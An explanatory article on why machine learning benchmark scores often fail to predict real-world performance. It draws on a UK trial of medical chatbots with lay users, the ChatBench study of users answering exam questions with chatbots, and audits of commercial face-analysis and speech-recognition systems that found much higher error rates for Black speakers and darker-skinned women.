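# Benchmark scores and real-world performance in machine learning systems that people use

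## What do "in vitro" and "in vivo" mean for machine learning?

A machine learning system is a computer program whose developers fit a mathematical model to many examples instead of writing out all its rules by hand. Spam filters, speech recognisers, recommendation feeds and chatbots all work this way. Before release, developers usually test the model by feeding it prepared items, comparing its outputs with known answers, and reporting a score. This is in vitro evaluation, a test of the model away from its users and its setting. In vivo performance is what the system achieves with its actual users in its actual setting.

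The terms come from biology. In vitro is Latin for "in glass", and biologists use it for experiments on cells or molecules in tubes and dishes, which are easier to control than experiments on living animals. In vivo means "within the living" and refers to experiments on whole organisms, including clinical trials on people. A compound that kills tumour cells in a dish may do nothing for a patient. In machine learning, the test set corresponds to the dish, and the whole system of people, software and habits in which the model is used corresponds to the organism.

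### A comment filter, from test set to daily use

Suppose a newspaper wants software that catches abusive comments under its articles. Its developers collect old comments, pay people to mark each one as abusive or harmless, and train a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) on most of them. They keep the other 10,000 out of training as a held-out test set, on which memorising the training comments does not help.

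If other teams start scoring their own filters on the same comments by the same rule, the set becomes a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a groove cut into a surface gave surveyors a reference point for measuring heights. Benchmarks cost little enough to run repeatedly during development, and some predict performance in real use fairly well.

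The scoring rule is a metric, a formula that turns a system's outputs into a number. Say that 500 of the 10,000 comments are abusive and the filter does this:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments (500) | 400 | 100 |
| Harmless comments (9,500) | 200 | 9,300 |

Accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right, here 9,700 of 10,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are abusive, here 400 of 600, or 67%. Recall is the share of abusive comments that the filter catches, here 400 of 500, or 80%. A program that never flagged anything would have a recall of zero and an accuracy of 95%.

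Most classifiers give each item a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which the system acts. ROC AUC evaluates the scores without a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case (an abusive comment) above a random negative one (a harmless comment). Suppose two abusive comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The abusive comment scores higher in five of the six possible abusive-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scoring comments at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

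When the newspaper switches the filter on, it faces many conditions that the benchmark didn't include. Someone has to choose the threshold, which the AUC does not supply. If the site receives 100,000 comments a day, then even if the error rates hold, the filter flags 2,000 harmless comments daily and lets 1,000 abusive ones through. Comments arrive as replies in an ongoing argument, while the labellers may have seen each one alone. People whose comments are blocked learn to misspell insults. New slang appears, and new events make people angry. Moderators review the flagged comments, but on a busy evening they may approve the filter's choices without reading the comments. Some wrongly blocked readers complain and others stop commenting. The newspaper wanted a discussion that people would care to join, and the test set doesn't measure whether the filter helped create one.

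Several methods get closer to that answer. The developers can run a new filter over last month's log and count how many of the comments removed by moderators it would have flagged. This is an offline metric, a score computed from recorded data without anyone seeing the system's output or reacting to it. In an A/B test, the newspaper randomly assigns live users to two versions of the system. Half the readers see pages cleaned by the old filter and half see pages cleaned by the new one, and the newspaper compares how often each group reports abuse. A field trial is a randomised study in which people do their own real work or study with the system. For instance, some moderators might get the filter for a month while others do not. Outsiders may carry out an audit, a systematic test of the deployed system for errors and unequal treatment, perhaps by posting harmless comments in several dialects.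 Developers can also build a simulated user, a language model instructed to act as a person using the system. This costs less than recruiting people, but it tests the system with a second model instead of a real person.

### Construct validity and external validity

Two older ideas from psychology and the social sciences help explain why a system can score well and still fail in use. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. If the newspaper's labellers mostly marked swear words, the filter's 97% measures how well it detects swearing, and it will let a polite threat through. A result has external validity if it also holds for other people, tasks and settings. A filter could detect abuse well among newspaper readers and still fail on a gaming forum.

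*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. Some benchmarks for language models reuse questions from the AIME, a school competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. The test is worded well, but people might draw conclusions from the scores that the test doesn't support.

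Choosing a measure is even harder for qualities vaguer than arithmetic. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2023) reviewed 122 studies of chatbots that help people complete tasks. They found that researchers set out to assess a wide variety of qualities, measured them in many different ways, and did not always clearly report how. Two chatbots may therefore both have good "usability" scores that measure largely different things.

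### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, made a similar distinction decades ago. An intrinsic evaluation tests a system by itself, while an extrinsic evaluation tests its effect on a larger task. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, illustrates the difference with a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical structure of sentences. An intrinsic evaluation measures how much of the structure the parser gets right, and an extrinsic one measures whether a program that answers questions gives better answers when it uses the parser. Karen Sparck Jones, who did much to establish the distinction, argued in 1994 that a proper test should cover variables of the environment as well as the settings of the system.

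The older terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, do not correspond exactly to in vitro and in vivo. If someone runs the parser inside the question-answering program on a file of stored questions, the evaluation is extrinsic but still in vitro, because no user is involved. Paying people to rate the fluency of a model's sentences does involve people, but the evaluation is still intrinsic because nobody is using the sentences for anything.

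"Human evaluation" in research papers is rarely a test in use, although it sounds like one. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (Bojic, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 173 papers from five leading NLP venues, all published since 2019 and all including some human evaluation. The evaluation was purely intrinsic in 153 papers (88%), purely extrinsic in seven (4%), and a mix of both in 13 (8%). The median paper used three evaluators and 100 items. Because the review left out papers with no human evaluation, the extrinsic share of the whole field may well be smaller.

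Cost explains much of this, but it matters because intrinsic scores do not always track extrinsic ones. *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (Belz, 2009) collected cases where they did not. In one experiment, doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions of the same data, but made better diagnostic decisions with the text. In a comparison of 15 text-generation systems, eight intrinsic measures agreed well with one another, but their correlations with three measures of how people performed a task were either insignificant or negative. Belz also objected that researchers accept an automatic metric if it agrees with human ratings but do not test the ratings themselves, so no result could show the ratings to be wrong. The organisers of a 2005 machine translation contest warned in a disclaimer that their evaluation "should not be construed as indicating how well these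 systems would perform in applications".

More recently, *Solving the Task but Not the Problem* (Braun, 2026) studied an email system in the customer service department of an energy broker. On labelled emails, the system identified the topic with 90% accuracy and the urgency with 85%. In daily use, judging by how often staff corrected it, the figures were 86% and 85%, so the models were nearly as accurate as in the test. The average time to handle an email was 3 minutes 19 seconds before the company turned the language features on, 2 minutes 39 seconds with them on, and 2 minutes 25 seconds after it turned them off again. Staff apparently worked faster because more mail was coming in. More than half of the emails fell into the topic "other", and more than half of the replies used none of the templates that the system could suggest, so it had little to speed up. Each phase lasted only ten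 days and the workload shifted between them, so the study cannot rule out a modest benefit, but the size of any benefit could not have been predicted from the 90% accuracy on labelled emails.

### What research papers report

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) attributes these habits to a difference between what researchers and the people who deploy systems want to know. Learner-centred evaluations test whether one learning algorithm is better than another, while application-centred evaluations aim to predict what will happen when a particular model is used in a particular setting. The paper compares judging a model without naming a use to judging a drinking glass without knowing whether it is for a toddler or for serving wine to one's boss.

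They then coded 200 papers from leading conferences, 100 on language and 100 on computer vision, published between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used data from a different distribution; some did both. Only 31 reported whether the differences between models were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or another measure of spread. Few papers broke their scores down by subgroup, none analysed fairness, and most included neither an error analysis nor examples of what the model did.

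For a paper about a learning algorithm, much of this is defensible. The difficulty starts when a buyer treats the same number as a verdict on an application. Hutchinson and colleagues set out the six assumptions that this requires as a chain of approximations, in which X is the input, Y the correct answer and Ŷ the model's output:

Understand(model + ecosystem) ≈ Utility(model + ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y) ≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y) ≈ average of Utility(ŷ, y) ≈ P(ŷ = y) ≈ P(ŷ′ = y′)

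The newspaper can apply this chain of assumptions to its filter. First, it cares only about consequences, so it ignores how it obtained the comments and paid the labellers. It reduces the setting to comments, labels and outputs, which leaves out the moderators and the commenters who adapt. It ignores the comment itself once the filter has produced an output, so it can't see whether the errors are concentrated in one dialect. It turns every result into a number and averages the numbers over everyone. It counts all errors as equally bad, including a missed death threat and a blocked joke, so the average becomes accuracy, P(ŷ = y). Last, it assumes that accuracy on the test comments (marked ′) will match accuracy on tomorrow's comments. Careful evaluators usually reject one or two of these assumptions. For example, a test on data from a new source drops the last one but may keep all the others.

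The papers in that sample predate the spread of chatbots, but surveys from 2025 and 2026 find much the same habits. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Sixteen per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In the 2022 count, 31 papers, also 16% of the sample, reported significance, though the two reviews counted slightly different things. Among 421 studies that applied language processing to students' course feedback, *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) counts 49, or 11.6%, that included evaluation by the intended users. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, writes that test-set performance still dominates the evaluation of language systems and that studies of real-world impact are rare, and rarer than in medicine.

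*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share using automatic metrics stayed at about 95%. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share that used a language model to judge another model's text rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked such judges against human judgements. Even that check would not have satisfied Belz, because it compares one intrinsic measure with another.

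None of these newer surveys repeats the 2022 coding, and they cover language far more than vision, so they don't show whether practice has improved everywhere. The complaint is also not new. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) draws on 257 papers about evaluation problems, the earliest from 1981.

### Where the gap can open

A good score can part company with good results in four places.

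The metric may summarise the model's errors badly. The newspaper's 97% accuracy doesn't show that a third of the flagged comments are harmless, but a different metric computed from the same outputs would have.

A test may cover only one component of the deployed system, such as a model, an interface, a user or a step in the workflow. A content moderation filter's score, for example, does not cover the moderators' queue, the appeals form or the threshold set at launch.

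Users can also create a gap between test scores and real-world performance, which is easiest to see with a chatbot that advises people on symptoms. Its model-alone accuracy is how often the model is right when a tester gives it the whole case. User-with-model accuracy is how often people are right after using it, which can be lower because people forget to mention things or misread the reply. Reiter cites a 2026 trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues in which performance dropped sharply when human users asked the questions.

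Finally, the evaluators may have measured a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the real-world outcome the system is meant to improve, such as correct decisions or better health. The newspaper can count removed comments far more easily than it can measure whether its readers now have better conversations. This problem is an old one in medicine. Belz gives the example of the drug cholestyramine, which lowered patients' cholesterol as intended but had no effect on how many of them died.

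## What happens when people use a chatbot that passes the test alone?

The trial that Reiter cites measured how much accuracy is lost when people use a chatbot, compared with testing the chatbot alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) help ordinary people work out what might be wrong with them and where to seek care. Andrew Bean, the first author, also led the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in February 2026, but the team collected its data between August and October 2024, using models from that year.

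### A medical trial with 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten vignettes, short descriptions of a patient who falls ill in everyday life. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. In one vignette, the reader is a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Every vignette included unnecessary background, so the reader had to pick out what mattered. The doctors revised each vignette until they agreed on the right "disposition", meaning the level of care the patient should seek: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key for the conditions.

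The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two cases each, until every group had produced 600 responses. For each case, they chose a disposition and named all the conditions they thought relevant. An answer counted as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list.

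The team tested each model alone by giving it the full text of the vignettes and the same two questions. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants who used those models did worse. None of the three chatbot groups named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of cases or chose the right disposition in more than 44.2%.

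The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users named one at most 34.5% of the time, so the control group's rate was at most about 48%, which is clearly better but still not good. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous "red flag" conditions. The groups did not differ significantly on dispositions. About 43% of all disposition responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

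Afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes, so the participants' opinions would not have revealed the problem.

### Where the correct answers went

Because the researchers kept the conversations, they could check whether the right condition ever came up.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
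|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Between a fifth and a third of the cases went wrong during the conversation itself. The same models now depended on what people told them. The team closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user with the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

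Small omissions could matter a great deal. Two people described the brain-bleed case to GPT-4o in very similar words: a terrible headache, a stiff neck, sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and a doctor would have asked the other one about that. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistent model behaviour, which it also is.

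The models caused some of the failures. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Several users also narrowed the possible replies by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

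The remaining loss happened after the model replied. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, participants named a relevant condition in only about half of the conversations in which GPT-4o had mentioned one (34.5 divided by 65.7 in the table).

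Participants had little basis for judging the suggestions. One explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld a symptom and later used it to check the model's answer. A few conversations recovered from a bad start, including one in which Llama 3 first misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and the user steered it to the right answer.

### Exam questions did not predict the result

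Developers often support claims about medical chatbots with MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the same three models the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten vignettes. Scores on these questions are a fairer comparison than overall MedQA scores because the questions cover roughly the same medical subjects as the vignettes.

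The models mostly passed MedQA, where the pass mark is about 60%. For each of the 30 pairs of model and vignette, the team compared the model's score on MedQA questions about the condition with the score of the participants who used the model. The exam score was higher in all 30 pairs for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for dispositions, which is unsurprising because multiple-choice questions are easier. But the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a model's exam score was a poor predictor of how well its users would do. In several cases the exam score was above 80% and the user score was below 20%. Some of the exam scores are noisy because they are based on very few questions, only six for tinnitus, but noise alone would not repeatedly produce differences of 60 points.

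Several features of the trial limit how well its results generalise. Participants were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms. Real patients know their own symptoms first-hand, so they might tell a chatbot more, though fear and exhaustion might make them tell it less. The cases were common conditions that people may recognise or can easily look up, which probably helped the control group. A chatbot might have a larger advantage with rare diseases. The scoring rule also favours long answers, because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses and each extra condition is another chance to match the list. Finally, users are unlikely to encounter any of the three models at the end of 2026.

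### The same gap on school questions

Medical cases are long, so people have to decide which parts to pass on, but a gap also appears when the whole problem fits into a few lines on the user's screen. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement.

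In the main study, 650 paid workers each answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, earning ten cents for every correct answer. Some had to try each of the nine questions themselves before the chat opened (the "answer-first" condition), and the rest went straight to the chatbot ("direct-to-AI"). The study therefore has accuracy on the same questions for the model alone, the user alone, and the user with the model.

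The researchers measured the model's own accuracy with the few-shot, letter-only method that leaderboards usually use, in which the prompt contains several solved examples and the model must reply with a single letter. They also used a free-text method, in which the model receives the question and the answer options and can reply in any form, and GPT-4o extracts the answer from the reply. Averaged over the ten combinations of subject and model, the letter-only score differed from user-with-model accuracy by 21 percentage points, and the free-text score differed by 10. About half of the error in the standard score came from an unnatural answer format, which developers can fix without recruiting participants.

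Even the free-text score only weakly predicted user-with-model accuracy on individual questions. The correlation across questions was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition. Only a handful of people answered each question, but Chang and colleagues calculated that sampling noise alone would have left a correlation between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding users' unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the observed correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63.

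GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3.1-8b also shrank when people used the models. Alone, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher on the free-text measure. With users, its lead was 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. Users working with GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8b, the split was closer to even, at 39% less accurate and 44% more accurate, partly because people noticed some of the weaker model's mistakes. A company could reasonably pay for the larger model if it expected a 25-point lead but not if it expected a 5-point one.

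Only 34% of the conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user entering the question almost word for word, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. To see what went wrong in the others, the researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that users got wrong with its help. Across more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36%, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of these users therefore never received the correct answer. Often they had asked a related but different question, or had left out something that a mathematics problem needed. A language model sorted the conversations into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

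The chatbot did help people in this study. Of the answers that users first got wrong alone, 54% became right after they talked to the chatbot, and only 10% of the right ones became wrong. This doesn't contradict the medical trial, because a chatbot can be better than no help and still worse than a good website. *ChatBench* compared people using a chatbot with people using nothing, whereas the medical trial's control group had the whole internet.

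*ChatBench* has its own artificial features. The researchers assigned the questions, each with a fixed set of options, and people answered them one after another in a single session. Both teams also tried replacing participants with simulated users, which performed better than real people unless the researchers first trained them on real conversations.

### Accounting for the fall from 95% to 34%

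If a developer could find out which part of the gap comes from the test and which from the user, it would know whether a better test could have predicted the result. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, attempted this division with the data from the medical trial. They write the difference between performance in deployment, R_D, and on the benchmark, R_B, as a sum with one term for each assumption that the benchmark makes and real use breaks:

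R_D − R_B ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

They sort the assumptions into two kinds. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that a query contains everything a doctor would include. These can be checked by comparing a sample of real conversations with the test items. Outcome assumptions are about what happens beyond the conversation, for example that the user adopts the model's answer, or that a correct diagnosis leads to better health. Checking these requires observing what people do, because conversation records don't show it.

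The calculation starts from the benchmark and drops one assumption at a time.

| What produces the answer | Accuracy | Drop | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, given the doctors' full text in one message | 95% | | |
| Model, given one message in the participant's words | 83% | 12 points | Task |
| Model, in a conversation of several messages | 64% | 19 points | Task |
| Participant, after the conversation | 34% | 30 points | Outcome |

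Task assumptions account for 31 points and outcome assumptions for 30. Raman and colleagues conclude that changes to benchmarks could close only about half the gap, and that the rest requires experiments with people. They also propose that benchmark designers publish their assumptions with the test.

The even split depends on the order of the steps, because each step starts from the accuracy the previous one left. Suppose the researchers had first spread the doctors' text over several messages and then switched to the participants' wording. The accuracies might have been 95%, 90% and 64%, and the 31 points would have divided into 5 and 26 instead of 12 and 19. The researchers acknowledge this and add that the total for the task assumptions is the same in any order.

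That holds only if both task steps come before the outcome step. In the last row of the table, 34% is about 53% of 64%, so participants keep roughly half of the correct answers. If they had kept the same proportion when the model still had the doctors' full text, accuracy would have fallen from 95% to about 50% in the outcome step. That step would then account for some 45 points, and both task steps together for only 16. Nobody has run the experiment in that order, and people might keep more of a model's suggestions when the model has more information. The example shows only that "half and half" describes one order of the steps from 95% to 34%. The paper describes the method as a rough way to rank assumptions and the case study as an illustration.

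The 64% is lower than the figures in the original trial, where the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7%, 67.0% and 73.2% of conversations, an average of 68.6%. The difference is within the margin of error for GPT-4o and Llama 3, but not for Command R+. The two teams may have counted differently, since a condition mentioned anywhere in a conversation is easier to find than one the model settles on. If 68.6% is used instead of 64%, the task assumptions account for about 26 points and the outcome assumptions for about 35, somewhat more than half of the total.

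The fall from 83% to 64% is the most surprising step, because further messages should give the model more information. The transcripts suggest that it happened partly because people asked narrow questions and got narrow answers, and because a few models dropped or diluted a good first suggestion. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao et al., 2025) cites research in which language models performed much worse when they received information over several turns than all at the start.

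The 34% is the share of people who named a plausible condition, not a health outcome. The trial did not measure whether they would have gone to hospital or recovered, so the 30 points cannot include any difference between a correct diagnosis and better health. The true effect of the outcome assumptions could be larger or smaller than 30 points.

### Users do not know what the model needs to know

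In both user studies, people left out information the model needed. This is normal in medicine, and doctors are trained to ask when the pain began, where it is, what makes it worse and what medicines the patient takes, because patients can't be expected to know which of these facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An exam vignette already contains the facts a doctor would gather in the interview, so a correct diagnosis shows that a model can interpret those facts but not that it can gather them.

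Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague first complaint and a problem that a clinician could work with. In one example, a patient writes, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." The patient reveals in later messages that they have diabetes, have skipped an insulin injection and are breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. The patient has no reason to mention diabetes in a message about food poisoning, so the model gets this information in time only if its replies prompt the patient for it.

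The best evidence that it helps for a chatbot to ask questions comes from people with real symptoms. In an experiment that Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) report in *SymptomAI*, 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their own health complaints with one of five randomly assigned chatbots between June 2025 and April 2026. One was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, instructed only to stick to health topics, so the user led the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own questions.

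The researchers then compared the chatbots' lists with diagnoses that 1,228 of the participants reported having received from a health professional. A list counted as correct if the diagnosis was among its top five. The interviewing chatbots were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, and each of the four outperformed it. The versions that asked standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy, and those that chose their own reached 72.1%. That difference could be due to chance, so having the chatbot ask questions seems to matter more than exactly which questions it asks.

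This result supports the explanation that missing information causes much of the conversational loss, without relying on vignettes or actors. It does not measure the other loss, between the model's suggestion and the user's conclusion, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what the users came to believe. The difference between its 70-odd per cent and the 34% from the medical trial is not evidence of progress, since including the right diagnosis is much easier for a model with five guesses than for a person with one or two. Users also reported the correct diagnoses themselves, and only those who had seen a professional could supply one.

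People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. Sayres and colleagues built a chatbot that asks about the user's circumstances before settling on an answer. They had 130 people try both it and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash with their own health questions, without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the chatbot that asked questions for its helpfulness, relevance and even efficiency. In earlier interviews, people valued such questions even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns. These are users' opinions, though, and the GPT-4o users in the medical trial also thought well of a tool that had not helped them.

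### Has the gap shrunk with newer models?

No published trial appears to have repeated the full comparison (the model alone, people with the model, and people with their usual sources) using medical chatbots from late 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap has shrunk. Higher test scores cannot settle this, because the 2024 models already scored about 95% alone on naming conditions and had almost no room to improve. Any large change would have to come from the conversation, with models asking better questions and explaining more clearly which of their suggestions fits best. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit.

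In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tested how recent models open a conversation by giving four scripted cases to three models that approximate the current ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. With no special instructions, the models gave home-care advice in 9 of 12 conversations before the patient had answered any questions. In many of these, they also asked questions in the same message, but a tired or frightened reader might stop before reaching them. The exception was the case that began with chest pain, a more alarming complaint than the others, where all three models gave emergency warnings and asked questions.

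A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the number of these conversations from 9 to 0, but the models' questions still missed important facts. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines without the instruction, and only one did with it. The counts show that the problem persists in 2026 and that a developer can remove part of it with a short instruction. They don't measure how common the problem is, because the researchers wrote the patients' messages and ran each case only once per model and condition.

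Outside medicine, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices access to several leading models for computer-based biology tasks. The novices outperformed a control group without AI on seven of eight benchmarks, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The models often did better still when working alone. Stronger models and more time with them can evidently help users a great deal, as *ChatBench* also found on a smaller scale, but people still get less from a model than it can deliver by itself.

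The closest thing to a repeat of the medical trial is a Chinese experiment that ended in July 2025. Its entry on Syfrah (2025), a website that carries clinical-trial records, lists a planned 6,360 participants and 48 vignettes. The experiment compared people using the DeepSeek models v3 and r1 with people using a search engine, and also tested models alone and 33 experienced doctors on the same cases. The entry gives no results, and any that appear will cover only models that were available in the first half of 2025.

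## What have audits of deployed systems found that headline scores hid?

An audit tests a product that people already depend on, whereas the chatbot trials gave volunteers invented cases or exam questions. The auditors choose a named system, collect cases that represent the people it affects, establish the right answer for each, run the cases through the system, and count the errors separately by group and by kind of consequence. They must be independent of the team that built the system, though they may work for the same company.

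Counting errors by group can reveal a serious problem behind a good overall score. The newspaper's comment filter was 97% accurate and blocked 200 of 9,500 harmless comments, or about 2%. Suppose 500 of the harmless comments were in one dialect, and the filter blocked 100 of those. It would then have blocked 20% of the harmless comments in that dialect and about 1% of the rest, while its overall accuracy would still be 97%.

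### Face analysis: a small group with most of the errors

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label the face in a photograph as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold these programs to developers, and none of the companies reported accuracy on existing benchmarks in its documentation. Microsoft's warned that the service "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

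Customers could have learned little from the existing benchmarks about how the programs performed on darker-skinned people. In IJB-A, a US government set of faces, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, another common set, 86.2% had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, a group with many women and a wide range of skin colours. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the others "darker". They ran the photographs through the programs in April and May 2017.

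| Share of faces mislabelled | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the photographs and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, so the overall score depends heavily on how many of them a test includes. With the same error rates for each of the four groups but IJB-A's mix of people, Microsoft's overall error would fall from 6.3% to about 2.2%, and IBM's from 12.1% to about 5%.

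Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether poor photographs explained the result, since the European parliaments' pictures tended to be sharper. They looked separately at the 437 South African members, whose photographs were consistent in pose and lighting. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour alone caused the errors. Facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs may also have contributed.

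In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the programs on the same photographs in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.72 to 8.3 points. Microsoft's overall error rate fell from 6.3% to below 0.6%. Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's had an overall error rate of 8.66% but mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women. Kairos's had an overall error rate of 6.60% but mislabelled 22.50% of darker-skinned women.

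Public criticism probably pushed the named companies to fix a problem that their competitors left alone. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not compare how much each company had improved. They also tested the systems on the same 1,270 people as before, so the results cannot show how far the improvement extends to other faces.

All of these figures describe products from 2017 and 2018. They measure errors in guessing gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. Police forces use face recognition to identify suspects, and the audit did not measure how often it makes errors in that task.

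### Speech recognition: twice the errors, fourteen times the useless transcripts

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested transcription programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. Each group supplied 2,141 snippets, 17 seconds long on average, and the researchers matched the two sets by the speaker's age and gender and by length. They compared each program's output with a human transcript and computed the word error rate:

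WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the human transcript. If someone says ten words and the program gets one wrong, leaves one out and adds one, the rate is 0.3.

The average error rate across the five programs was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's program did best, with rates of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's did worst, with 0.45 and 0.23. The rate for Black men was 0.41, the highest of any group.

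An average error rate does not show how many transcripts were usable. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. That share was about fourteen times as high for Black speakers, although their average error rate was less than twice as high.

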